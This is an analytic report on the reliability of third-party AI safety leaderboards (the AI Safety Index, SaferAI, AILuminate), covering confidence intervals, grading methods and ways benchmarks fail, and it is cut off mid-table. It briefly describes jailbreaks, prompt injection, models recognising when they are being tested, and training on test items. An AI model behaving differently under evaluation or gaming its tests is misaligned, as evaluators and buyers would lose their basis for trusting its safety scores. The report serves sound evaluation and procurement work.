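# How reliable third-party AI safety leaderboards are for policy and procurement decisions

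## What safety leaderboards measure and who relies on them

A safety leaderboard is a public ranking of artificial intelligence (AI) companies or models by a score for safety, truthfulness or resistance to misuse. Most of the ranked models are large language models, programs that answer questions, write text and code and, increasingly, carry out tasks with other software. The companies that train them, known as developers, run their own safety tests but seldom publish results that buyers can compare. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, includes a table of results for seven leading models on nine public tests of safety and responsible behaviour. Most of its cells are empty, and only one developer had reported results on more than two of the tests. Outside organisations now publish leaderboards to help fill this gap.

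Safety leaderboards rank either companies or models. A company scorecard grades what a company does and discloses, including its policies, risk assessments and published research. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, a panel of experts gives AI companies letter grades. A model leaderboard scores how a model behaves when tested. HELM Safety, which Stanford researchers run, tests each model on several benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers) covering topics such as social bias, self-harm and harassment, and reports an average score between 0 and 1. Either kind of score can be high when the other is low. For example, a company with careful policies can release a model that is easy to misuse.

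Leaderboard publishers aim at a wide audience. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the launch announcement for one ranking, presents it as a measure for anyone "from the public to policymakers". *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments on draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) strongly recommends that application developers consult safety benchmarks and leaderboards when they choose a model. It focuses mainly on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Developers who offer closed models over the internet usually add some safety filters, but users of open-weight models often have to add their own. Journalists also use these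 scores when they report on the state of AI, as *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out, so the scores reach readers who never see the method behind them.

*From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, from data scientists to policymakers, about how they choose language models. Even the technical staff struggled to relate leaderboard scores to their own use of a model. They also said that raw scores would incline them to choose the top scorer and pass over models that might work equally well in practice and suit the city better in other ways. Interviews in one city are limited evidence, and the tests discussed measured general knowledge more than safety. Still, choosing the top scorer is the habit that does the most damage when the gap between first and second place is due to measurement error.

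### From a test item to a rank

A test item might ask a model to write a message that would trick a pensioner into giving away a bank password. A judge decides whether the model's answer is a refusal or usable help. The publisher then divides the number of failures by the number of trials and ranks the models by the result. Errors can enter at every step, and fixing one usually doesn't fix the others.

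A few hundred test items cover only a small part of what people might ask a model, and if the items are public, a developer may have trained its model on them, deliberately or not. NIST has started a testing programme on hidden data partly for this reason, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes. It also matters whether the items are plain requests or attacks, because models that do well on plain requests can do badly on attacks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it is meant to refuse, for instance by presenting the request as fiction. A prompt injection is a hostile instruction hidden in something the model reads while working for a user, such as a web page or an email. In a public prompt injection contest run by Gray Swan, a security company, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and attacks succeeded against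 every model at least some of the time.

A model can also respond differently to the same prompt on two occasions, even with its randomness setting at zero, and different hosting companies may run the same model in noticeably different ways. Both warnings come from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies. Another problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which means that testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

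Because human graders are slow and expensive, most publishers use an automated judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. Its mistakes matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a model gives harmful help in 20 of 1,000 answers, and the judge catches all 20 but also marks 3% of the 980 harmless answers as harmful. The roughly 29 false alarms raise the published failure rate from 2% to 4.9%, so most of the recorded failures are judge errors. Adding more test items does not help, because the false alarms increase in proportion. In its guide, the International Network therefore asks evaluators to check the judge against human graders on a representative sample.

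Publishers have to choose how to turn verdicts into a rate. For attacks, they usually report the attack success rate, the share of hostile attempts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. If each attempt independently succeeds 5% of the time, an attacker with ten attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Two publishers could therefore correctly report 5% and 40% for the same model, if one measures success per attempt and the other measures it over ten attempts.

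Ranking models by their rates hides how large the gaps between them are. On HELM Safety, most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98, according to Stanford HAI, which suspects that the tests are no longer fine-grained enough to separate the leading models. Models several places apart in such a table may differ very little.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far a score would stay the same if someone repeated the measurement with other items, other runs or another judge. Validity is how far the score reflects the property that it is supposed to measure. (Engineers also call a system reliable when it works without failing, and the researchers behind Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) write about the reliability of AI agents. That is a property of the agent and not of the test.)

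A safety score can be consistent without measuring what a buyer needs to know. In a hypothetical case, a city wants a chatbot that will not help with benefit fraud. A publisher writes 2,000 English requests, each containing the word "fraud", "forge" or "fake", and one model refuses 1,980 of them, or 99%. A month later the publisher repeats the test with new requests of the same type and a new judge, and the model refuses 1,978. But the model has only learned to refuse when one of those words appears, so the score measures its sensitivity to three English words rather than its refusal to help with fraud. When a resident asks in Dutch for a rent letter from a landlord who does not exist, the model writes it. The model also refuses to tell a caseworker how to spot a forged payslip, which is an over-refusal because the request is harmless.

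Repeating a test cannot expose a mismatch between the test and its intended use, because every repetition has the same flaw. Someone has to compare the test with the use. Statistics are therefore much more useful for assessing a test's reliability than its validity. NIST lists the mismatch among its open research questions and notes that people generalise some evaluation results beyond the test setting without justification.

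### How far chance alone can move a score

When every trial ends in either a pass or a failure, the basic tool is the standard error of a proportion:

√(p(1−p)/n)

Here p is the observed failure rate and n is the number of trials. The standard error estimates how much the rate would typically shift if the publisher drew a new set of similar items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error next to every score. The range within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate is a 95% confidence interval. If the test were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true rate.

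If a model fails 5 of 100 trials, its measured failure rate is 5%, with a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95/100), or about 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 9.3%, so the model could be failing once in 140 requests or once in 11. With 5 failures in 1,000 trials, the rate is 0.5%, the standard error is about 0.22 percentage points, and the interval is 0.06% to 0.94%. This interval is much narrower in percentage points but about as wide relative to the rate, because the relative precision of a rare event's estimated rate depends mostly on how many times the event occurred. If the rate had stayed at 5%, with 50 failures in 1,000 trials, the interval would have been 3.6% to 6.4%, about a third as wide as with 100 trials.

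The formula is known to work poorly with small samples and rates near zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true rates. With 100 items per test, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When a model never fails, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The alternatives they recommend include the Wilson interval, which any statistics package will compute.

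| Result | Observed rate | Simple 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 failures in 100 | 5% | 0.7% to 9.3% | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 5 failures in 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.06% to 0.94% | 0.2% to 1.2% |
| 50 failures in 1,000 | 5% | 3.6% to 6.4% | 3.8% to 6.5% |

Both methods assume that the items are independent, but in safety tests they often aren't. For example, a publisher may take 100 harmful requests and rewrite each in ten ways. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by assuming independence. At that ratio, 1,000 related items would give a score only slightly more precise than 100 unrelated ones.

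NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarises a technical report of February 2026, also distinguishes a model's performance on a benchmark's specific questions from its expected performance on all questions of the same sort. The latter is harder to estimate precisely, and NIST found that two models can differ clearly on the benchmark's questions without differing clearly on the broader set. Buyers nearly always want to know about the broader set, because their users will ask questions that aren't in the benchmark.

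### Four decisions and the precision they need

A regulator can use a rough score to decide whom to inspect. If it oversees nine companies and has staff for three inspections, the low scorers only need to be more likely than the others to have problems. Inspecting the wrong company wastes some weeks of work, but the inspection will correct the mistake. The greater danger is that a company with problems scores well and is never inspected, so the score's validity matters more than its precision. Company scorecards suit this use fairly well. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* similarly describes that index as more useful for judging a vendor's governance than for ranking products.

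Excluding a supplier is a more serious step, but a small test can justify it if even the favourable end of the confidence interval is unacceptable. If a buyer tolerates failures in at most 10% of trials and a model fails in 40 of 100, the simple 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 50%. Neither chance nor a moderately careless judge could plausibly explain a failure rate so far above the limit. With 12 failures in 100, the result would not justify exclusion, because the interval extends down to about 6%, which is within the buyer's limit.

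A minimum requirement reverses the burden, because the unfavourable end of the interval has to meet the threshold. If a contract requires a failure rate below 1% and a supplier reports 5 failures in 1,000 trials, the supplier passes under the simple formula, which gives an upper limit of 0.94%, but fails under the Wilson interval, which gives 1.2%. The contract therefore has to specify the method of calculation as well as the threshold. It also needs to name the version of the test, the judge and the number of attempts per item, since changing any of them can move the same model across the threshold.

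Choosing between two suppliers is usually the most demanding use of a leaderboard, because good candidates tend to have similar scores and both scores contain error. For separate samples, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. If one model fails 5% of the time and the other 3%, with 100 trials each, the 95% confidence interval for the 2-point difference runs from −3.4 to +7.4 points, so the apparently worse model may well be the better one. With 1,000 trials each, the interval runs from 0.3 to 3.7, just above zero. Scores near the middle of the scale are noisier. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for these comparisons, a 2-point gap in accuracy on a few thousand items is often within the noise.

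If both models answered the same items, buyers can estimate the difference between them more precisely by comparing results item by item, as Miller advises. Models tend to fail on the same requests, and this comparison cancels out that shared difficulty. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results, the interval in the 1,000-trial example narrows to between 0.8 and 3.2 points. The publisher must release results for each item, or at least the standard error of the difference, and a table of totals contains neither. If the interval still includes zero, price, language or contract terms are better grounds for the choice than rank.

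## The AI Safety Index: an expert panel grades companies

The AI Safety Index is a company scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on the most advanced AI. The institute has published four editions since late 2024, most recently the Summer 2026 edition in July 2026. An expert panel assigns the letter grades, so their reliability depends on whether different qualified people, given the same evidence, would have assigned about the same grades. The standard error of a proportion doesn't apply because the grades don't come from pass-or-fail trials.

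### From evidence to grade

Staff at the Future of Life Institute picked nine companies, mostly for how capable their models are, and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. They collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, each covering a single topic, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find safety flaws or publishes its whistleblowing policy. Most of the evidence came from the companies' own documents. The rest came from press reports, benchmark scores published by others and a survey of the companies.

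The staff sorted the indicators into six domains and wrote a grading sheet for each, with the companies side by side. In the row on biological and chemical weapons, the sheet summarises what Anthropic tested, how it tested, and what it concluded. The entry for DeepSeek reads only "Not Mentioned".

Seven reviewers, six of them academics and one the head of an advocacy group, then graded the companies in the domains closest to their expertise. They gave each company one letter grade per domain and did not grade individual indicators. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator, so one could base a governance grade mostly on whistleblowing and another mostly on the company's legal structure. The institute allows this so that experts can emphasise what they consider most critical.

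The institute converts each letter grade to a number, with 4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on, and steps of 0.3 or 0.4 for plus and minus grades. It then averages the reviewers' grades in each domain. If four reviewers give a company C+, C, C and D+ for governance, the domain score is the mean of 2.3, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.3, which is 1.9, or a C-. The overall score is the mean of the six domain scores.

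| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
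| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it contains. Existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, has four indicators, and information sharing has ten. The institute acknowledges that the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address existential risk strategy, but it includes the domain because it considers such planning urgent. Without this domain, Anthropic's score would be about 2.9, a B-. A city buying a chatbot for its housing office may well give existential safety less weight than the index does.

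The letter grades also depend on how scores are rounded. All the published scores are consistent with rounding down to the nearest grade. In the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), Google DeepMind scored 1.55 and got a D+ (1.3), although its score was closer to a C- (1.7). Rounding down matters more at the bottom of the scale, because the gap between D- and F is 0.7, about twice the size of the others. Three companies failed in Summer 2026, one each from the United States, China and Europe, and the institute made this one of its key findings. If it had rounded to the closest grade, up or down, only Mistral would have failed.

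### OpenAI's fall from C+ to C

In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a score of 2.31, just above the 2.3 needed for a C+. Seven months later, OpenAI scored 2.28 and got a C, with a downward arrow beside its name in the results table. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as far, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its letter grade didn't change and it got no arrow. The institute lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in the table but as a C+ in its text.

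| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | 2026 only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | neither time |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | 2025 only |
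| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | neither time |

One reviewer's grade can change a company's overall score by more than 0.03. In a domain with three graders, a reviewer who gives a B- instead of a C adds 0.23 to the domain score and 0.04 to the overall score, which would have been enough to keep OpenAI at C+.

The panel and the indicators also changed between the editions. Two reviewers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, left the panel and Robert Trager joined it. The institute added two indicators to the current harms domain, one on serious safety incidents and one on military use. The eight companies in both editions lost 0.16 points on average, so OpenAI did better than most. The companies' practices may have got worse, the new panel may have been stricter, or the new indicators may have lowered the grades. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.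 The institute could narrow them down by reporting how the grades given by the six reviewers who served both times changed.

OpenAI's total also stayed nearly constant while its domain grades changed more. They fell in risk assessment, governance and information sharing, and rose in current harms and existential safety. OpenAI dropped from B to C+ in risk assessment, but the institute names it the new leader in that domain because Anthropic's grade fell too. The domain grades are more useful than the overall letter for a regulator deciding what to ask OpenAI about.

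### Confidential grades and agreement between reviewers

The institute publishes averages and a selection of the reviewers' comments but keeps individual grades confidential. An average of 2.0 could come from four reviewers who all gave a C, or from two who gave an A and two who gave an F. Readers can't tell which, or how many people graded each domain. The Winter 2025 edition required at least three graders per domain, while the description of the Summer 2026 grading gives no minimum. The newer edition also prints domain results only as letters, whereas the older one gave numbers.

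With the individual grades, outsiders could calculate how well the reviewers agreed. The usual statistics correct for agreement by chance, which can be high when most companies get the same grade. Suppose two reviewers each fail six of the nine companies and reach the same verdict on seven of them, or 78%. If they had chosen their six at random, they would still have agreed on 56% on average. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two raters, divides the agreement beyond chance by the greatest possible agreement beyond chance:

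κ = (0.78 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.5

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these two reviewers are halfway between. Letter grades need a version of this measure that treats C and C+ as a smaller disagreement than C and F.

The spread of the grades would also give a margin of error. Suppose, for illustration, that four reviewers grade each domain and that their grades typically differ from the average by 0.7, about two steps. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the overall score is 0.7/√24, or 0.14, and OpenAI's 95% confidence interval runs from 2.00 to 2.56. The gap between two companies would have to exceed about 0.4 to be statistically significant. Google DeepMind's lead of 0.69 over Meta would exceed that threshold, Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI would fall just short of it, and the 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud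 would fall far below it.

The errors are probably not independent. A strict reviewer who grades several domains lowers all of those scores, which makes the overall level less certain. But the same reviewer is strict with every company, so comparisons within one edition are less affected. OpenAI's drop of 0.03 would be distinguishable from chance under these assumptions only if the reviewers were almost unanimous, with a typical spread of about 0.05, a sixth of the smallest step on the scale.

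The institute reports that reviewers disagreed about governance at companies with little evidence either way. Some found hardly anything to evaluate in DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that these companies also had no reported retaliation against whistleblowers. Confidentiality may help reviewers grade frankly, since some of them work in a field that the graded companies help to fund. The institute could maintain that confidentiality and still publish the number of graders and the spread of grades for each domain.

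### The survey and the superintelligence statement

The survey has 35 questions, mainly on subjects companies publish little about, such as whistleblowing, external testing and the internal use of new models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it in 2026. Answering can raise a company's grade because it gives the reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack, and because "survey engagement" is one of the ten indicators in information sharing.

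In each of the last two editions, the five companies that answered took the top five places. Meta rose from sixth to fourth when it started answering, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh when it stopped. The Future of Life Institute has acknowledged such an effect before, crediting OpenAI's rise in the Summer 2025 edition partly to the company information it shared for the index (*Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*).

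Still, survey participation can't explain the whole ranking. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025), only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) answered in Summer 2025, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind finished in the top three without answering. DeepSeek's score has since fallen further than xAI's, although its participation didn't change. Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its Grok model had generated sexual images of children. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to fill in a safety questionnaire. If a reviewer weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, moving one of them from F to A would add 0.07 to the overall score, which is too little to lift Meta two places but more than twice OpenAI's fall.

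Another information-sharing indicator records whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute organised the statement, as reported in Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) and the institute's own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The announcement lists Stuart Russell, one of the index's reviewers, among the signatories. The Winter 2025 index described the statement as issued by the institute, but the indicator's definition in the Summer 2026 edition calls it an open letter endorsed by a broad coalition and omits the institute's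 role.

So the publisher gives companies credit for supporting its own campaign. The effect looks small, because Z.ai is the only one of the nine companies whose chief executive signed, and its information-sharing grade still fell from C- to D. But a procurement officer who cites the index could have trouble defending this indicator to a losing bidder, since it records a political position rather than a safety practice.

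The publisher's wider interests also deserve attention. In an interview for Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025), the institute's president, Max Tegmark, blamed weak safety practices on a lack of regulation and said companies should have to convince experts that a model is safe before selling it. Low grades support that case. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several prominent panel members share the institute's strong concerns about advanced AI. The institute responds to such doubts in its method section, stating that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. A shared outlook would probably affect how high the grades are more than how the companies rank, except where a company's whole approach differs from the one the reviewers favour. There is little sign that the panel favoured a donor. Elon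 Musk supported the institute in its early years, according to The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025), but his company xAI failed.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release open-weight models, because their customers add the safety controls they need. This objection has some force in the current harms category, where one indicator measures whether a developer prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A developer can do little about that once people have downloaded the parameters. But releasing open weights doesn't explain Mistral's other failing grades. Mistral committed at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a safety framework and hasn't done so, and a company can release open weights and still have a whistleblowing policy.

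### What the evidence leaves out

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges limits in its evidence. Companies control most of what they disclose, so a reviewer often can't distinguish a company with weak safety practices from one that merely says little about them. The index leaves out some important practices, such as spending on security against model theft, because information about them is so rarely public. The institute also can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. For example, the evidence that Anthropic has substantially implemented its safety framework is Anthropic's own answer to the survey.

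The institute also acknowledges limits in the measurement itself. Reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and their freedom to weight the indicators can make grades less consistent across domains and reviewers. Safety culture is hard to observe from documents. In the current harms domain, the institute advises readers to treat benchmark results as a floor, because many harms, such as AI-associated psychosis, are difficult to count or attribute.

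A regulator choosing whom to inspect can still reasonably start with a company that got a low grade because it stayed silent, since an inspector with legal powers can demand the documents that the institute couldn't see. Buyers usually lack such powers and can't treat the grade as a substitute for asking the supplier for evidence.

### Reading the Chinese companies' grades

All three Chinese companies ranked in the bottom five, but the institute warned its reviewers against a simple comparison and gave them a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain. American companies often make voluntary safety commitments, while Chinese companies are accountable mostly to the state. Chinese providers must register their algorithms, assess security before release and label AI-generated content, and can face fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Voluntary standards often become requirements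 in practice because regulators refer to them. The institute writes that Chinese companies may make few voluntary commitments partly because of these differences.

The summaries help show whether the legal setting could explain a low grade. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek all got an F in risk assessment. The institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers frontier AI risks, such as help with making weapons or loss of control. Shenzhen requires advance assessment of high-risk applications, but that rule doesn't apply to these three companies, which are based elsewhere. A draft Shanghai standard lists dangerous capabilities to test for, but it is not in force. The reviewers therefore had no similar legal duty to count in the companies' favor, and the grades reflect a lack of public evidence.

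Companies are harder to compare on information sharing because three of its ten indicators concern a G7 reporting scheme, an EU code of practice and the commitments from the Seoul summit. According to the grading sheet, the Chinese companies are not based in a G7 country. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got their best grade, a C-, in current harms, where Chinese law requires labels on AI-generated content. That grade was higher than Meta's.

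Reviewers seem to have given limited credit for legal compliance. The institute comments that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect their regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership", and describes complete deference to the government on existential risk as passivity. Expecting initiative from a leading developer is defensible, but it means a buyer can't tell from Z.ai's D- whether the company obeys enforceable rules on labelling or data.

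### SaferAI's fixed criteria

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, uses a stricter method to grade a narrower subject, companies' written policies for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated these policies, known as safety frameworks, at twelve companies on 65 criteria with fixed weights. SaferAI took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them against set limits, treating them with safeguards, and governing the process.

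Each criterion has a checklist and a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A criterion gets 0% if the framework doesn't mention it and 50% if the framework addresses it moderately. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
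| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

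The percentages are low partly because the benchmark is deliberately aspirational. A company that matched the highest score among the twelve companies on every criterion would still reach only 51%. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*, which used a more lenient standard, gave Google DeepMind 75% for an earlier set of policies, before the company had published a policy on scaling up its models responsibly. A percentage from one scorecard therefore can't be used as a pass mark for another.

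SaferAI publishes far more of its reasoning than the Future of Life Institute does. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it gives the score, quotations from the framework, an explanation and suggestions for improvement, which total more than 100,000 words. A company that objects to a score can point to the passage it thinks SaferAI misread, and a regulator can look up the results for a single criterion. For example, seven of the twelve frameworks score 0% on internal audit.

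The check on the raters is weaker. One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This process catches slips and inconsistencies, but it doesn't show how often raters would agree independently, because the reviewers saw the first scores before forming their own view and the team then resolved most disagreements through discussion. Stelling and colleagues describe no agreement statistic, and they concede that reasonable evaluators could differ on whether a passage meets a criterion. Measuring agreement would require two people to score the same frameworks separately before comparing their scores.

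The two organisations' grades offer a rough substitute, because the index's safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators but the index's own panel does the scoring. Five companies appear in both SaferAI's table and the Winter 2025 index, the edition closer in time. Both put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last, but they disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta. The panel gave Google DeepMind 2.45 and Meta 1.62, a gap of more than two grade steps. SaferAI put Meta ahead by one percentage point, because Meta's framework makes firmer commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release. So the two sets of graders differed greatly on the gap between these two companies, even though they assessed the same topics.

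Because SaferAI's weights are fixed, readers can test how much its ranking depends on them. If risk identification counted double, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic, by 33.0% to 32.6%. If risk treatment counted double, Google DeepMind would pass Meta. Anyone can calculate this from the published table, and a regulator that cares most about governance can make its own ranking. The weights are still SaferAI's judgement of what matters, but readers can see and replace them. They can't do this with the index, because its seven reviewers don't state their weights and may apply different ones to different companies.

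A fixed method also makes scores easier to compare over time. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that SaferAI had already used 65 criteria in its July 2025 ratings, and SaferAI intends to keep its method unchanged. A change in a company's score is therefore more likely to come from a change in its framework than from a change in the graders. But scores can go out of date quickly. SaferAI rated the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 with one that, according to the Future of Life Institute, weakened its commitment to pause development.

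The drawback of a checklist is that it rewards what a document contains. A company can earn points for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to be useful, and SaferAI acknowledges that its method wouldn't detect this. The method also doesn't test whether companies keep their promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the documentation it had promised in its framework. The index's reviewers can take such problems into account. They marked Meta down in governance because its treatment of dissenting employees didn't match its whistleblowing policy, which a checklist applied to the policy alone would have missed.

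Publishing criteria also makes it easier for companies to tailor their frameworks to them. SaferAI discloses in a footnote that it helped G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, write its framework. G42 came third overall and second in governance. The help may have improved the framework, but readers can't tell from the ranking whether G42 manages risk well or had good advice on what the graders look for. A regulator that wrote these criteria into a licensing rule would have the same problem with every applicant, and would need auditors to check what each company does in practice.

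## AILuminate: an industry consortium grades models

AILuminate is a model leaderboard from MLCommons, a consortium that grew out of a project for measuring the speed of AI hardware. MLCommons released the first full version in December 2024 with the AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore nonprofit that develops AI testing tools. The benchmark scores models' answers to harmful requests and gives each model one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) write in *AILuminate* that the overall grade should help non-technical people with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a system. The paper's contributors included staff from Google and Meta, whose models AILuminate grades.

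### What counts as a violation

The benchmark covers twelve hazards. Five can cause physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Five more are non-physical: nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are hazards only in some settings, and users of the standard can leave them out.

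Each test consists of one prompt and one answer, and graders judge only the answer. For most of the crime categories, a model may describe the crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. For specialised advice, which covers financial, medical, legal and electoral questions, graders check for a disclaimer and ignore whether the advice is correct. A city chatbot therefore passes if it recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and adds that the user should ask a doctor, but fails if it gives the correct polling hours without a disclaimer or a link to an official source.

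All the prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users, and the score counts only violations. A model that refused every request would therefore get the top grade, so buyers need a separate test for over-refusal.

### Hidden prompts and contaminated training data

MLCommons keeps half of its prompts secret to prevent contamination, the leak of test items into a model's training data. It has 12,000 practice prompts for developers and 12,000 official prompts for grading, with 1,000 per hazard in each set. Ghosh and colleagues say that a tenth of the practice set is public and the rest is available on request, but on its website MLCommons describes the whole set as public. MLCommons also has reserve prompts that it can swap into the official set.

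Both sets are random draws from the same pool, so a model should do about equally well on each. Suppose it violates the standard on 4% of practice prompts and 5% of official ones. If the prompts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. The gap would be unlikely to be due to chance, and MLCommons would have reason to suspect that the model had memorised practice prompts.

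But this comparison can miss a broader kind of overfitting. The same three suppliers wrote both sets and could produce several variants of one original prompt, so a hidden prompt may closely resemble a public one. A developer that trained on the practice set could improve its score on both sets, and the gap between the scores would stay near zero. The model might have become safer in general, or it might only have learned the suppliers' style.

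Secrecy is also hard to maintain when MLCommons tests a model over the internet, because the prompts pass through the developer's servers. Ghosh and colleagues include this risk in a questionnaire on ways the benchmark could fail. One remedy listed there is to confirm with the developer's engineers that they will not record the prompts. The questionnaire also lists precautions that MLCommons had not taken, such as searching the web for copies of its prompts and comparing its prompts with those from real use. The questionnaire later grew into BenchRisk, a method for scoring benchmarks' weaknesses. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) explains that the researchers recorded problems even when they had no solution. Buyers can therefore ask about particular weaknesses before they rely on a grade.

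### How the automated judges err

AILuminate v1.0 combines the verdicts of several automated judges. Some are open safety models with extra training for this task, and others are general language models given detailed instructions. Three people labelled each sample answer in the training data, and the majority verdict counted. MLCommons keeps secret which judges it uses and how it combines their verdicts. A developer with the same judges could use them to filter its model's answers and get a perfect score even if the model weren't perfectly safe.

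MLCommons tuned the judges to miss as few violations as possible, so they often mark harmless answers as violations. Ghosh and colleagues consider judge error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed and warn that the error band around a result can span more than one grade.

### From a violation rate to a grade

A model's score is the percentage of its answers that the judges mark as violations. MLCommons divides this by a reference system's score, and the ratio determines every grade except Excellent. To set the reference, it takes the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and uses the worse of their scores. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for 15 systems, all built on models from 2024.

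| Grade | Violation rate | Systems with this grade |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% | None |
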